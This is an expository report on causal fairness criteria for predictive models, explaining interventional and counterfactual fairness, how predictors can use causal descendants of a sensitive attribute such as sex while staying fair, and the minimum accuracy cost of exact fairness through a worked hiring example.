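# Accuracy and fairness when predictors use causal descendants of a sensitive attribute

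## The problem and the causal terms it needs

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to keep automated predictions about people from discriminating by sex, race, age or some other *sensitive attribute*. A predictor is a rule, usually fitted to past records by machine learning, that uses facts about a person to estimate an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or how well an applicant would do a job. Many fairness criteria are statistical and compare rates between groups, such as the share of men and the share of women whom a system recommends. Other criteria are causal and concern the sensitive attribute's influence on the prediction, whether direct or through other variables.

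A construction company might want to predict how well applicants would do heavy manual work. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example. Sex influences muscular strength, and strength influences how well someone does the work. A predictor that uses measured strength will therefore score men higher on average, even if it doesn't use the applicant's sex. One cautious remedy is to exclude strength and everything else that sex influences. The resulting prediction is fair in a causal sense, but the remedy can remove most of the useful information. When Zuo and colleagues tried to predict loan defaults without unfairness by age, age directly or indirectly influenced every other variable in their causal graph, so the remedy left nothing to predict from.

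Must a fair predictor ignore everything that the sensitive attribute influences? If not, how much accuracy must be lost to make a predictor fair? Answering either question precisely requires precise definitions of "influences" and "fair".

### Causal models and interventions

The usual framework is the *structural causal model*, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a set of observed variables: for the construction company, sex, measured strength and the score on a written safety test. Behind these stand background variables, also called noise, which cover whatever else bears on the observed ones (diet, inheritance, a bad night's sleep before the test) and which no observed variable causes. Finally, each observed variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and its own noise. For strength this might be

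strength = f(sex, noise).

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) gives a fuller hiring example, in which a physical test score depends on gender, one medical result, educational background and noise.

In these equations, a change on the right-hand side changes the left, but not the reverse. For example, a person's strength would have been different if their sex had been different, but the person can't change their sex by getting stronger. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives the model's *causal graph*. The standard assumption is that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

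A *descendant* of sex is any variable that we can reach from sex by following arrows. Strength is a descendant, and so is the record of how much an applicant lifted in a previous job, if strength affects it. The written test is a non-descendant if no chain of arrows leads from sex to it. A non-descendant can still correlate with the sensitive attribute when a third variable influences both.

An *intervention*, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the model, this replaces the equation for A with the constant a. To find the effect on the other variables, we draw the noise terms from their usual distribution and compute the remaining equations in the order of the arrows, with A set to a. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of each variable under do(A = a).

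Intervening on a variable differs from selecting people by its value. If the company selects very strong applicants, it gets a group made up mostly of men. If it could set everyone's strength to the same high value, the mix of men and women would stay the same, because the equation for sex would not change. For the sensitive attribute A, intervening and selecting often give the same result. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *Interventional Fairness* (2019), the source of the central definition below, that when A has no causes in the graph, the distribution of a variable under do(A = a) is its distribution among the people who have A = a.

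That convenience depends on assuming that A shares no causes with the other variables and that the noise terms are independent of one another. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, found both assumptions in almost every model in the literature on counterfactual approaches to fairness, and they doubt that both hold in practice. For law school applicants, the assumptions would imply that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the entrance test, and their grades would have been indistinguishable from those of the women who did apply.

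A prediction is another variable in such a model. We write Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the prediction. The equation for Ŷ is the predictor itself, so we know it exactly, whereas we seldom know the equation for strength exactly. In this report, fairness is a property of Ŷ. Sex may well influence Y, the actual outcome of the work, and the choice of predictor does not change that influence.

### Interventional fairness and admissible attributes

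In its simplest form, *interventional fairness* holds when the predictions have the same distribution whatever value we set A to:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′)), for every y and every pair of values a and a′.

The predictor is fair if its scores would have the same distribution whether everyone in the applicant pool were a woman or everyone were a man, with strength and all the other consequences of sex changing accordingly.

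A predictor that rewards strength fails, but many people would object that strength is exactly what an employer should consider for heavy manual work. The same objection applies to the case of the University of California, Berkeley, which faced a discrimination suit in 1973. According to Salimi and colleagues, the university had admitted 34.6% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes and 44.3% of the men, but women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and admissions within departments slightly favoured women. If a free choice of department is a legitimate reason for a gap, the overall difference is not evidence of discrimination.

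An attribute is *admissible* if A may influence the prediction through it without this counting as unfair. Choice of department at Berkeley and strength at the construction company are examples. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) introduced a forerunner of this idea, "resolving variables". The data don't determine which attributes are admissible. Salimi and colleagues leave that classification to the user, as part of stating the problem. It depends on the setting, since a strength test that suits a building site would be hard to defend for a desk job.

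Write M for the set of admissible attributes. The general definition is then

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(M = m)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(M = m)),

for all values of y, a, a′ and m. With M empty, this is the simple version again.

Declaring an attribute admissible usually loosens the requirement, but it can also tighten it. Salimi and colleagues give the example of a college with two departments, here called physics and history. Physics admits 16 of its 20 male applicants and 16 of its 80 female applicants, while history admits 16 of 80 men and 16 of 20 women. The college as a whole admits 32 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women, so it satisfies the simple version of the criterion, because the two departments' opposite biases cancel out. Treating department as admissible means holding it fixed, and the college then violates the criterion. With everyone in physics, a man's chance of admission is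 0.8 and a woman's is 0.2.

The definition also has to hold M fixed by intervention, because comparing men and women who applied to the same department can give a different answer. In another of the invented colleges, half of each sex is qualified, and both departments admit every qualified applicant and nobody else. Most of the qualified women apply to physics and most of the qualified men to history. In the records, physics admits all 10 of its male applicants but only 40 of its 50 female applicants, and history admits 40 of 90 men but only 10 of 50 women. These rates make both departments look biased against women, though neither is. If we assigned applicants to departments regardless of their wishes, half of each sex would get in.

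Papers define "interventional fairness" differently. Salimi and colleagues call a predictor "interventionally fair" only if it satisfies the equality for every set of variables one might hold fixed, and "justifiably fair" if it satisfies the equality for every set that includes the admissible attributes. Zuo and colleagues and Chikahara use "interventional fairness" for the single equality above, where only the admissible attributes stay fixed. The rest of this report uses the term in that weaker sense.

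### Counterfactual fairness

Interventional fairness concerns whole populations. A rejected applicant may want to know something narrower, namely whether she herself would have had the same score as a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a definition on that thought. Let Ŷ(a) be the prediction a person would receive with A set to a, and let X be that person's other observed attributes. A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if

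P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y, every record (x, a) and every alternative value a′. Both sides concern the same person, with the same record. Only the hypothetical value of A differs.

Working out the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose strength equals 2A plus noise, where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and a woman's measured strength is 0.5. First, we infer from her record that her noise term is 0.5. Second, we set A to 1. Third, we recompute everything downstream of A with her noise term unchanged, which gives a strength of 2.5 and a new score from the predictor. Counterfactual fairness requires this score to equal her actual one.

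Equal distributions do not guarantee equal treatment of each person. Suppose half the applicants for a job have even file numbers, independently of sex, and the company hires men with even numbers and women with odd ones. It would hire half the pool under either intervention on sex, so the rule is interventionally fair. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. Salimi and colleagues give an example with this structure, except that the deciding factor is hidden. The rule in their version satisfies even counterfactual fairness, because that criterion compares probabilities given the person's record, which contains no information about the hidden factor. "The same prediction for each person" is therefore an exact description of counterfactual fairness only when the record and the model together determine everything the prediction depends on.

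Counterfactual fairness does imply interventional fairness when there are no admissible attributes. If the two sides of the counterfactual equation agree for every record, they still agree after we average over all records, and the averaged equation is the simple version of interventional fairness. If, in addition, A has no causes in the model and the noise terms are independent, setting A gives the same distributions as selecting on A. Interventional fairness without admissible attributes then amounts to *demographic parity*, which means that the groups, as they actually are, receive the same distribution of predictions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley case without hidden common causes.

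Some writers went further and claimed that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. Silva (2024), a co-author of the original definition of counterfactual fairness, disputes this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He argues that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity but was built without regard to counterfactuals, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits all the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. The file-number rule is a simple example of this.

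Interventional fairness is weaker than counterfactual fairness, but it is more practical because it requires less causal knowledge. Counterfactual fairness depends on the model's equations, including their noise terms, and different equations can fit the same data. We can compute interventional distributions from the distribution of the observed variables if we know the causal graph and there are no hidden common causes. Sometimes a partly directed graph, in which some arrows have no known direction, is enough. However, interventional fairness gives an individual applicant no assurance about her own case, as the file numbers illustrate.

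### What a fair predictor can always use

One class of predictors is safe by construction. Zuo and colleagues state the result as a lemma: *any function of the admissible attributes and the non-descendants of A is interventionally fair.*

To prove this, we set A to a and the admissible attributes to m, so the admissible inputs equal m for every a. Neither A nor any of its descendants appears in the equations of the non-descendants, since a variable with A or a descendant of A among its causes would itself be a descendant. For any given draw of the noise, the non-descendants therefore take the same values under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). Since none of the predictor's inputs change, the distribution of Ŷ doesn't change either.

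Kusner and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for counterfactual fairness, for predictors that use only non-descendants of the sensitive attribute. The result does not extend to predictors that also use admissible attributes. If strength is admissible, a predictor based on strength is interventionally fair but not counterfactually fair, because the woman in the example above would have had a measured strength of 2.5 as a man, and so a different score.

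The lemma also permits some inputs that look wrong. A cause of A is a non-descendant of A, so a predictor that must be fair by race could use the race of the applicant's mother and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is then the choice of sensitive attributes, and that anyone who counts race as sensitive should count mother's race as well.

The condition in the lemma is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. For example, the file-number rule has sex itself as an input and still satisfies the interventional criterion. In a less contrived case, a predictor can use a descendant and stay fair if A has no overall influence on the prediction. Kusner and colleagues allow for this but do not expect it to happen in general. The stricter, original sense of the term allows far fewer exceptions. Salimi and colleagues prove that a predictor is justifiably fair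 if every directed path from A to the prediction passes through an admissible attribute, and that the converse also holds if no influences in the model cancel exactly. A predictor that uses a descendant and relies on such a cancellation can therefore be fair only in the weaker sense.

### Three reference predictors

Studies of the cost of fairness measure their methods against a few fixed points, and three of them recur.

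The *unconstrained predictor*, which papers tend to label "Full", uses every variable, including A, and has no fairness requirement. With enough data, no other predictor that uses the same variables has a lower loss. Loss is the average penalty for error, typically the mean squared difference between Y and Ŷ for a numerical outcome or the share of wrong predictions for a yes-or-no outcome.

The *unaware predictor* leaves out A and uses every other variable. People often mean this when they call a system "blind" to sex or race. Leaving out A guarantees very little, because other variables can act as proxies for it. Salimi and colleagues give the example of postcodes, which tend to predict race in the United States because of its history of segregation. They also describe Amazon's experimental recruiting system, which learned to favor men from ten years of the company's hiring data. Amazon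 edited the system to make it gender-neutral but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways, and dropped the project in 2017.

Leaving A out of a predictor can even introduce unfairness where there was none. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer bases its predictions on car colour alone, it will charge members of that race more.

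The *non-descendant predictor* uses only variables that A does not influence. By the lemma, it is exactly fair, and it remains so if we add admissible attributes to its inputs. Zuo and colleagues call it "IFair". Chikahara calls the version that uses all the true non-descendants "Oracle", because it requires the true graph. Chikahara's experiments also include "No-DesCs", which drops only the groups of variables that are certain to be descendants given an incompletely known graph. No-DesCs may therefore still use some descendants, so the lemma does not guarantee that it is fair.

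### A running example

A model small enough to solve by hand will help to make the cost of fairness concrete. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let N, U and e be standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), independent of A and of one another. Then let

D = 2A + U,

Y = N + U + A + e.

The predictor may use A, N and D but has no access to U or e. The goal is to predict Y with the smallest possible mean squared error.

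In the construction company example, A is sex, with 1 for men. N is the written test, a non-descendant of A. D is measured strength, a descendant of A, and U is the part of strength unrelated to sex. Y is job performance, and e is luck. Switching A from 0 to 1 raises measured strength by 2 but performance by only 1, so the strength test overstates the effect of sex on performance. Suppose the company therefore treats strength as inadmissible. Interventional fairness then takes its simple form, with M empty.

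U appears in both equations, so it is a hidden common cause of D and Y. This does not invalidate the fairness calculations, because they depend only on how A influences the predictor's inputs, and A, N and D have no hidden common cause.

Here, the unconstrained predictor uses A, N and D, the unaware predictor uses N and D, and the non-descendant predictor uses only N. U matters as much to performance as N does, and D is the only observed variable that carries information about U. Discarding D because sex influences it therefore also discards the information about U, even though sex does not influence U.

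## When a predictor can use descendants and stay fair

A fair predictor does not have to ignore everything that the sensitive attribute influences. In the running example, measured strength is D = 2A + U. Anyone who knows an applicant's sex can subtract 2A from the test result and recover U, the part of strength that sex does not influence. The predictor

Ŷ = N + (D − 2A) + 1/2

uses both A and a descendant of A, yet its value is always N + U + 1/2. Intervening on A changes neither N nor U, so the predictions have the same distribution under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1), and the predictor is exactly fair.

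### The running example solved

The unconstrained predictor is N + D − A, which equals N + U + A. It leaves out only the luck term e, so its mean squared error is 1. The non-descendant predictor is N + 1/2, the written test plus the average of A. It also leaves out U, which has variance 1, and the difference between A and its average, which has variance 1/4, so its mean squared error is 2.25. The fair predictor that uses strength leaves out only e and A − 1/2, so its mean squared error is 1.25.

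Dropping the strength test therefore raises the error by 1.25 over the unconstrained predictor. Exact fairness requires an increase of only 0.25 here, as the next section explains, so the other 1 is unnecessary.

The unaware predictor cannot use A. Its best form is N + D − p(D), where p(D) = 1/(1 + exp(2 − 2D)) is the probability that an applicant with measured strength D is a man. Its error is about 1.11. We measure unfairness as the mean prediction under do(A = 1) minus the mean prediction under do(A = 0). This gap is 1 for the unconstrained predictor, because D rises by 2 and the term −A subtracts 1. It is 1.45 for the unaware predictor, because D still rises by 2 but p(D) rises by only 0.55 on average. Removing sex from the inputs makes the predictor both less accurate and less fair, because the strength test exaggerates the difference in performance between men and women, and the term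 −A corrected for that.

| Predictor | Formula | Mean squared error | Gap in mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | N + D − A | 1 | 1 |
| Unaware | N + D − p(D) | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Fair, using the descendant | N + D − 2A + 1/2 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Non-descendant | N + 1/2 | 2.25 | 0 |

The fair predictor appears to treat some pairs of applicants unequally. If a woman and a man have the same written score and a measured strength of 1, she gets N + 1.5 and he gets N − 0.5. The stricter sense of interventional fairness rules this out, because when D is held fixed, there is no change in D for the term −2A to offset.

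Kusner and colleagues answer a similar worry by pointing out that such a comparison involves two different people, not one person and their counterfactual self. The woman's U is 1 and the man's is −1, so she is strong for a woman and he is weak for a man. In this model she would also do the job better, and even the unconstrained predictor puts her one point ahead. The fair predictor widens her lead to two points because it removes the effect of sex on performance as well. A company that objects to this can declare strength admissible.

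### The general rule for linear models

Suppose that all the equations are linear, and write t for the list of total effects of A on the features. The total effect on a feature is the amount by which it changes when A rises by 1. To find it, we multiply the coefficients along each chain of arrows from A to the feature and add up the results. Each feature then equals its total effect times A, plus a remainder that A does not influence. Let a predictor have weights w on the features, a weight v on A and a constant c. Under do(A = a) it equals

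Ŷ = (w·t + v)a + w·R + c,

where R is the list of remainders and w·t is the sum of each weight times the matching total effect. Changing a shifts the whole distribution of predictions by a multiple of w·t + v. With no admissible attributes, the predictor is therefore fair exactly when

w·t + v = 0.

In the running example, A has a total effect of 2 on D, and D has weight 1, so A needs weight −2 to cancel that effect. The unconstrained predictor gives A weight −1, which leaves a gap of −1 + (1 × 2) = 1. A has no total effect on its non-descendants, so they may take any weight.

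This is a single equation, however many descendants there are. With ten descendants, the rule determines one weight and leaves ten free, whereas dropping the descendants and A sets all eleven to zero. Training is no harder, because substituting v = −w·t turns the predictor into a weighted sum of adjusted features, whose weights can be fitted by ordinary regression. Each adjusted feature is the original feature minus A times A's total effect on that feature.

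*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* derived this rule for a single feature in a model that also has an admissible attribute. There, t includes only the effects that bypass the admissible attribute. Suppose the weight an applicant lifted in a previous job is L = D + A + noise, perhaps because supervisors gave men the heavier loads. The total effect of sex on L is 3, of which 2 comes through strength. The company has to subtract only A from L if strength is admissible, but 3A if it is inadmissible.

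Ordinary training sometimes produces the right offset without a fairness constraint. In the red-car example, race (A) influences the colour of the car (X) but not accidents (Y). Kusner and colleagues write this as X = αA + βU and Y = γU. Least squares on X and A then gives X the weight γ/β and A the weight −αγ/β, so the prediction is γU, which is fair. Kusner and colleagues also consider cases in which A influences Y, directly or through X. Least squares then picks up that influence too, and the unconstrained predictor is no longer fair.

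The rule depends on causal effects, which a regression does not always estimate correctly. Regressing a feature on A gives the total effect of A on that feature if nothing influences both. Suppose the sensitive attribute is religion, and region of birth influences both religion and schooling. The regression slope then mixes the effect of religion with that of region, so using it to subtract religion's effect removes the wrong amount. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* warns of this problem with the common practice of "regressing out" an attribute.

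### When A may not be an input

If a company does not record applicants' sex, or cannot use it, the weight v is zero and the rule becomes w·t = 0. With only one descendant, a linear predictor must then give that descendant a weight of zero. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* notes that when there are admissible attributes, dropping a feature such as L also removes the legitimate influence that reached it through strength.

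However, the effects of A on two descendants can cancel. Let D₁ = 2A + U₁ be measured strength and D₂ = A + U₂ be height in suitable units, where U₂ is independent of everything else. The rule requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 0, so the predictor may use D₁ − 2D₂, which equals U₁ − 2U₂. This predictor gives taller applicants lower scores, even though height is irrelevant to the job, because it uses height as a proxy for A, which is not among its inputs.

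The stand-in is noisy, which limits how much it improves accuracy. Suppose performance is N + U₁ + A + e, as before. The best linear predictor that satisfies the rule is N + (D₁ − 2D₂)/5 + 1/2, and its mean squared error is 2.05, only slightly below the non-descendant predictor's 2.25. If the variance of U₂ were 0.1 instead of 1, the best weight would be larger and the error would fall to about 1.54. As the variance approaches zero, the error approaches 1.25, which is the error possible with A as an input.

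Another response is to estimate A. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) regresses all the features on an estimated sensitive attribute and keeps the residuals, the parts of the features that the regression doesn't account for. These residuals are uncorrelated with the estimate but not necessarily with A. For example, suppose the company uses data unrelated to U to estimate the probability that each applicant is a man, and the estimate accounts for half the variance of A. The regression then subtracts twice the estimate from D. The average estimate differs by only 0.5 between men and women, so the average residual of D still differs by 1, half the original difference.

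Some nonlinear predictors can use D without A and remain interventionally fair, though not counterfactually fair. A predictor could use the distance |D − 1|, for instance, which has the same distribution under both interventions because women's strength centres on 0 and men's on 2. In the running example this would be pointless, because the distance carries no information about performance.

### Residuals and latent causes

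Subtracting an average effect is enough only if A shifts a feature without changing the shape of its distribution. Suppose men's strength varies twice as much as women's, so that D = 2A + (1 + A)U. Subtracting 2A leaves U for women and 2U for men. The averages match, but a company that hired the top tenth of a mixed pool by this residual would hire 17% of the men and 3% of the women.

Subtraction is safe under the assumption of *additive noise*, which means that each feature equals some function of its causes, not necessarily linear, plus an error term whose distribution A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues applied this method to a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades without unfairness by race or sex. They assumed that undergraduate grades and entrance test scores were both descendants of race and sex, which left no inputs for a predictor restricted to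 non-descendants. They therefore regressed each on race and sex and predicted first-year grades from the residuals.

Kusner and colleagues also built a predictor on a weaker assumption, that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, is independent of race and sex and influences both the scores and the first-year grades. The method infers the probable values of this variable from each student's record and predicts from those. Unlike the residual method, it doesn't treat everything left over in a score as meaningful, but someone has to specify how knowledge produces each score. They chose a normal distribution for undergraduate grades and a Poisson distribution, which is usual for counts, for the entrance test. They regard the residual method as extracting the most information but also making the strongest assumptions.

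A predictor that relies on a hidden variable can still be unfair if the record does not determine that variable exactly. Suppose the strength test measures men precisely but women with a lot of error. A good estimate of a woman's U stays close to the average, because a high result may be a fluke. If the predictor reports its best estimate for each applicant, the women's predictions vary less than the men's, even though U has the same distribution in both groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that demographic parity need not hold in such cases. In this example, both demographic parity and interventional fairness fail.

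In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) deal with this by comparing people with the same value of the hidden variable. In their example, a student's gender and hidden ability influence coursework, which influences a later grade. They read the counterfactual question as "what would this student's prediction be with the same ability, another gender and a fresh draw of luck?" They prove that, under this reading, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability. Because ability is independent of gender in their model, averaging over ability shows that such a predictor is also interventionally fair.

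Their method corrects an existing predictor without retraining it. It first ranks a student's original prediction among those for students of the same gender and ability. It then looks up the prediction at that rank in each gender group and averages these, weighting each group by its size. If the groups are equally large and the predictions at the student's rank are 12 and 14, the corrected prediction is 13. Since few students share exactly the same ability, the method groups them into ability intervals. Generali Lince and colleagues measure the remaining unfairness by the squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far each group's predictions would have to move for the distributions to match. They prove that this unfairness shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3) in the number of students n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the guaranteed limit therefore takes roughly eight times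 as much data. The method also needs the student's gender, A, at prediction time, and it needs a known formula that recovers ability exactly from coursework and gender, which is a demanding requirement because nobody observes ability.

### Matching ranks

Ranks can also replace subtraction when adjusting the features themselves. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) give the example of a bank predicting whether borrowers will repay. Gender influences education, and both influence salary. If a woman has more education than 60% of women, the method assigns her the level that exceeds that of 60% of men. It then finds her salary's rank among women with her original education and assigns her the salary at that rank among men with her adjusted education. The method goes through all the descendants of A in causal order, leaving admissible attributes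 unchanged. In the example where men's strength varies more, it would recover U correctly.

Any predictor that uses only the adjusted data is interventionally fair. It is also counterfactually fair if each person would keep their rank under a change of A, but no data can confirm that they would. Suppose that strength really equals U for women and 2 − U for men, and that the effect of U on performance is likewise reversed for men. The data would look the same as in the running example. But a woman with a measured strength of 0.5 would have had a strength of 1.5 as a man, rather than 2.5, and the fair predictor N + D − 2A + 1/2 would then have given her one point less. The predictor would remain interventionally fair, because the two distributions of predictions would still match.

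Plečko and Meinshausen's method requires the causal graph, a sensitive attribute that has no causes in that graph, and no hidden common causes. When a feature has only a few possible values, such as the number of previous jobs, many people share a rank, and the method has to break ties at random.

### Combining a record with its counterfactual

Instead of extracting the part of a feature that A does not influence, one can combine the feature with the value it would have had under a different A. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, proceed as follows:

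1. Infer a person's background noise and compute their counterfactual features for every other value of A.
2. Apply a *symmetric function*, one that ignores the order of its inputs, to the actual and counterfactual features. An average is an example.
3. Train a predictor on the result, together with the inferred noise.

For a woman with a measured strength of 0.5, the counterfactual strength is 2.5 and the average is 1.5. Had she been a man, her measured strength would have been 2.5 and her counterfactual strength 0.5, so the average would have been the same. The predictor's inputs would not have changed, so neither would its output, whatever form the predictor takes. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang prove that every predictor built on such a representation is counterfactually fair.

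The paper presents the method as a way to use all available features, unlike predictors that use only non-descendants. The method is closer to residual and latent-variable methods than this suggests. In the running example, the average of the two strengths is always U + 1, which is the residual plus a constant. More generally, if the causal model reproduces the features exactly from A and the noise, the combined features contain only information that is already in the noise. They can still help in practice, either because they put the information in a form that a simple predictor can use or because an imperfectly learned model leaves some useful information out of the noise. In the second case, the proof of exact fairness no longer applies.

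A predictor can also average predictions instead of features. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version that weights each prediction by the probability of the corresponding value of A. The unconstrained predictor N + D − A gives the woman with strength 0.5 a prediction of N + 0.5, and would give her N + 1.5 if she were a man. The average is N + 1, which is also what the fair predictor at the start of this section gives her. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that this kind of combination is optimal among counterfactually fair predictors, but lists the need for access to true counterfactuals as a main limitation. Both ways of averaging need the person's A and a causal model detailed enough to compute what would have happened under another value of A.

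### Choosing features by tests of independence

All the methods described so far transform the features, and most need substantial causal knowledge. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for data whose causal graph is unknown. The method keeps or drops each feature without transforming it, and uses A only during selection, so the finished predictor doesn't need A.

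The method runs two rounds of statistical tests. The first round keeps any feature that is independent of A given some subset of the admissible attributes, possibly the empty set. The second keeps a feature that failed the first if it adds no information about Y beyond the admissible attributes and the features already kept. The rationale is that the best possible predictor would ignore such a feature, so including it does no harm.

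A descendant can pass the first round only if its connection with A runs through admissible attributes. Suppose strength is admissible and an applicant's lifting record depends only on strength and chance. Among equally strong applicants, the record is then unrelated to sex, so the company may use it. If there are no admissible attributes, the first round tests whether a feature is independent of A. Galhotra and colleagues assume *faithfulness*, which means that causal influences never cancel exactly and so always leave a statistical trace. Every descendant therefore fails this test. In the running example, the method would drop D, even though D carries information about Y, and would end up with the non-descendant predictor, whose error is 2.25. The method doesn't test D and A together, though the pair might be harmless where D alone is not.

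Some safe descendants fail both rounds. Suppose growing up on a farm makes people stronger and also improves their lifting technique. Strength is admissible, and the lifting record depends on strength and technique. Among equally strong applicants, women are more likely than men to have grown up on farms, because a woman is less likely to reach a given strength without that background. The lifting record is therefore related to sex even among these applicants. Yet if we fix everyone's strength by intervention, sex has no influence on the record, so a predictor that uses both strength and the record is fair. Galhotra and colleagues prove that a feature is safe if it is not a descendant of A once we delete all arrows into the admissible attributes, but their tests cannot find every such feature. Finding them all requires an intervention or knowledge of the graph.

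Galhotra and colleagues point out that the safety of the second-round features depends on the predictor ignoring them. Yet in their experiments, the trained classifier used several of these features. If A influences a feature that the classifier uses, the proof no longer guarantees fairness. Features from the first round don't have this problem, as long as the tests are right. With many features, some tests will give wrong results by chance, so Galhotra and colleagues reduce the number of tests by checking groups of features together.

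*Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) narrows the search to the *Markov blanket* of the outcome, a set of variables that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about the outcome. The method accepts a feature from this set if the feature is independent of A given A's Markov blanket. This test can accept features that violate interventional fairness if A's blanket contains inadmissible descendants. For example, if sex influences strength, and strength influences the lifting record, the record is independent of sex given strength, so it would pass even if the company had declared strength inadmissible.

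*Capuchin* (2019) changes the rows of the training data instead of the columns. It adds or deletes records until the inadmissible attributes provide no information about Y beyond what the admissible ones provide, so using them would not improve a classifier's predictions. Since the method classifies every attribute other than A as admissible or inadmissible, a company would have to declare even the written test admissible to benefit from the test. The method secures the stricter kind of fairness that rules out offsetting, but for the same reason it loses the information about U.

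### When descendants add nothing

Even when a method can handle descendants, using them may not improve accuracy. Under squared error, adding a set of adjusted descendants improves a fair predictor only if the expected outcome varies with the adjusted values among people who have the same non-descendant values.

Suppose performance were N + A + e, without U. Measured strength would still correlate with performance, and the unaware predictor would still use it, but only as a clue to the applicant's sex. Subtracting 2A from measured strength would leave U, which would no longer affect performance. So the best fair predictor would be N + 1/2, with or without the strength test.

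The same happens if a descendant has no variation of its own. If a previous employer issued uniforms in one size for men and another for women, sex would completely determine uniform size, and nothing would remain after the subtraction.

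## The least accuracy that exact fairness can cost

In the running example, the fair predictor that uses strength has a mean squared error of 1.25, and the unconstrained predictor has an error of 1. The *cost of fairness* is the increase in the lowest achievable loss when a predictor has to be fair. Here it is 0.25 if no fair predictor has an error below 1.25.

### The order of the losses

Each fairness criterion allows some predictors and forbids others. If a looser criterion allows every predictor that a stricter one does, the best predictor under the looser criterion is at least as accurate as the best one under the stricter criterion.

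Suppose that there are no admissible attributes, and consider all predictors that use A and the features. By Kusner and colleagues' lemma, every function of the non-descendants is counterfactually fair. Every counterfactually fair predictor is in turn interventionally fair, as the first section showed by averaging over records. The lowest achievable losses are therefore in this order:

unconstrained ≤ interventionally fair ≤ counterfactually fair ≤ non-descendant.

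The order holds for every loss function, and neighbouring losses can be equal. In the running example, the four losses are 1, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.25.

The unaware predictor's place in this order varies. In the running example its error is 1.11, lower than that of any fair predictor. But suppose sex had no effect on performance, so that Y = N + U + e. The unconstrained predictor would then be N + D − 2A, which is exactly fair and has an error of 1. The unaware predictor could not subtract 2A, so its error would be about 1.45, and its average prediction would be 0.9 higher if everyone were a man than if everyone were a woman.

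The order also depends on having no admissible attributes. If strength is admissible, a predictor that rewards strength is interventionally fair but not counterfactually fair, and the reverse is true of N + D − 2A. Neither criterion is then looser than the other, so either could have the lower loss.

### The cost of counterfactual fairness

Zhou, Liu and colleagues calculated the exact cost of counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. Write V for the background causes that, together with A, produce the features. In the running example, V is the pair (N, U). The result rests on two assumptions:

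1. A and V are independent.
2. Once we know A, the features determine V and V determines the features.

The running example satisfies both. Given an applicant's sex, the two test results determine N and U exactly. The luck term e stays unknown, but this doesn't matter because e affects only performance, not the features.

The second assumption is more demanding. It fails, for instance, if the company records only whether each applicant passed the strength test. Many values of U lead to a fail, and some of the women who failed would have passed if they had been men, while others would not. Zhou and colleagues expect that exact recovery is unnecessary in practice, as long as the features carry a lot of information about V.

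Under these assumptions, each record has exactly one counterfactual record. Counterfactual fairness then means that the predictor gives both records the same prediction.

The counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest squared error is the weighted average of actual and counterfactual predictions from the previous section. Among people with the same background causes v, let m₁ and m₀ be the expected outcomes with A = 1 and A = 0. A counterfactually fair predictor must give all of these people the same prediction. Because A is independent of V, a share p of them have A = 1, whatever v is. The prediction with the lowest squared error is therefore their average outcome, p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

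This number differs from the best prediction by (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) for people with A = 1 and by p(m₁ − m₀) for people with A = 0. The average squared difference is

p(1 − p)²(m₁ − m₀)² + (1 − p)p²(m₁ − m₀)² = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)².

Since p(1 − p) is the variance of A, averaging over all values of V gives the cost under squared loss:

cost = Var(A) · E[(E[Y | V, A = 1] − E[Y | V, A = 0])²].

In the running example, Var(A) is 1/4, and switching A from 0 to 1 raises everyone's expected performance by 1. Exact counterfactual fairness therefore raises the lowest possible error by at least 0.25, so no counterfactually fair predictor has an error below 1.25.

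In this formula, the accuracy lost depends on how much the expected outcome differs between a person and their counterfactual, not on how much A affects the features. If men were stronger by 20 units instead of 2, the accuracy lost would still be 0.25, because the predictor could subtract 20A. In Kusner and colleagues' red-car example, no accuracy is lost because race has no effect on accidents.

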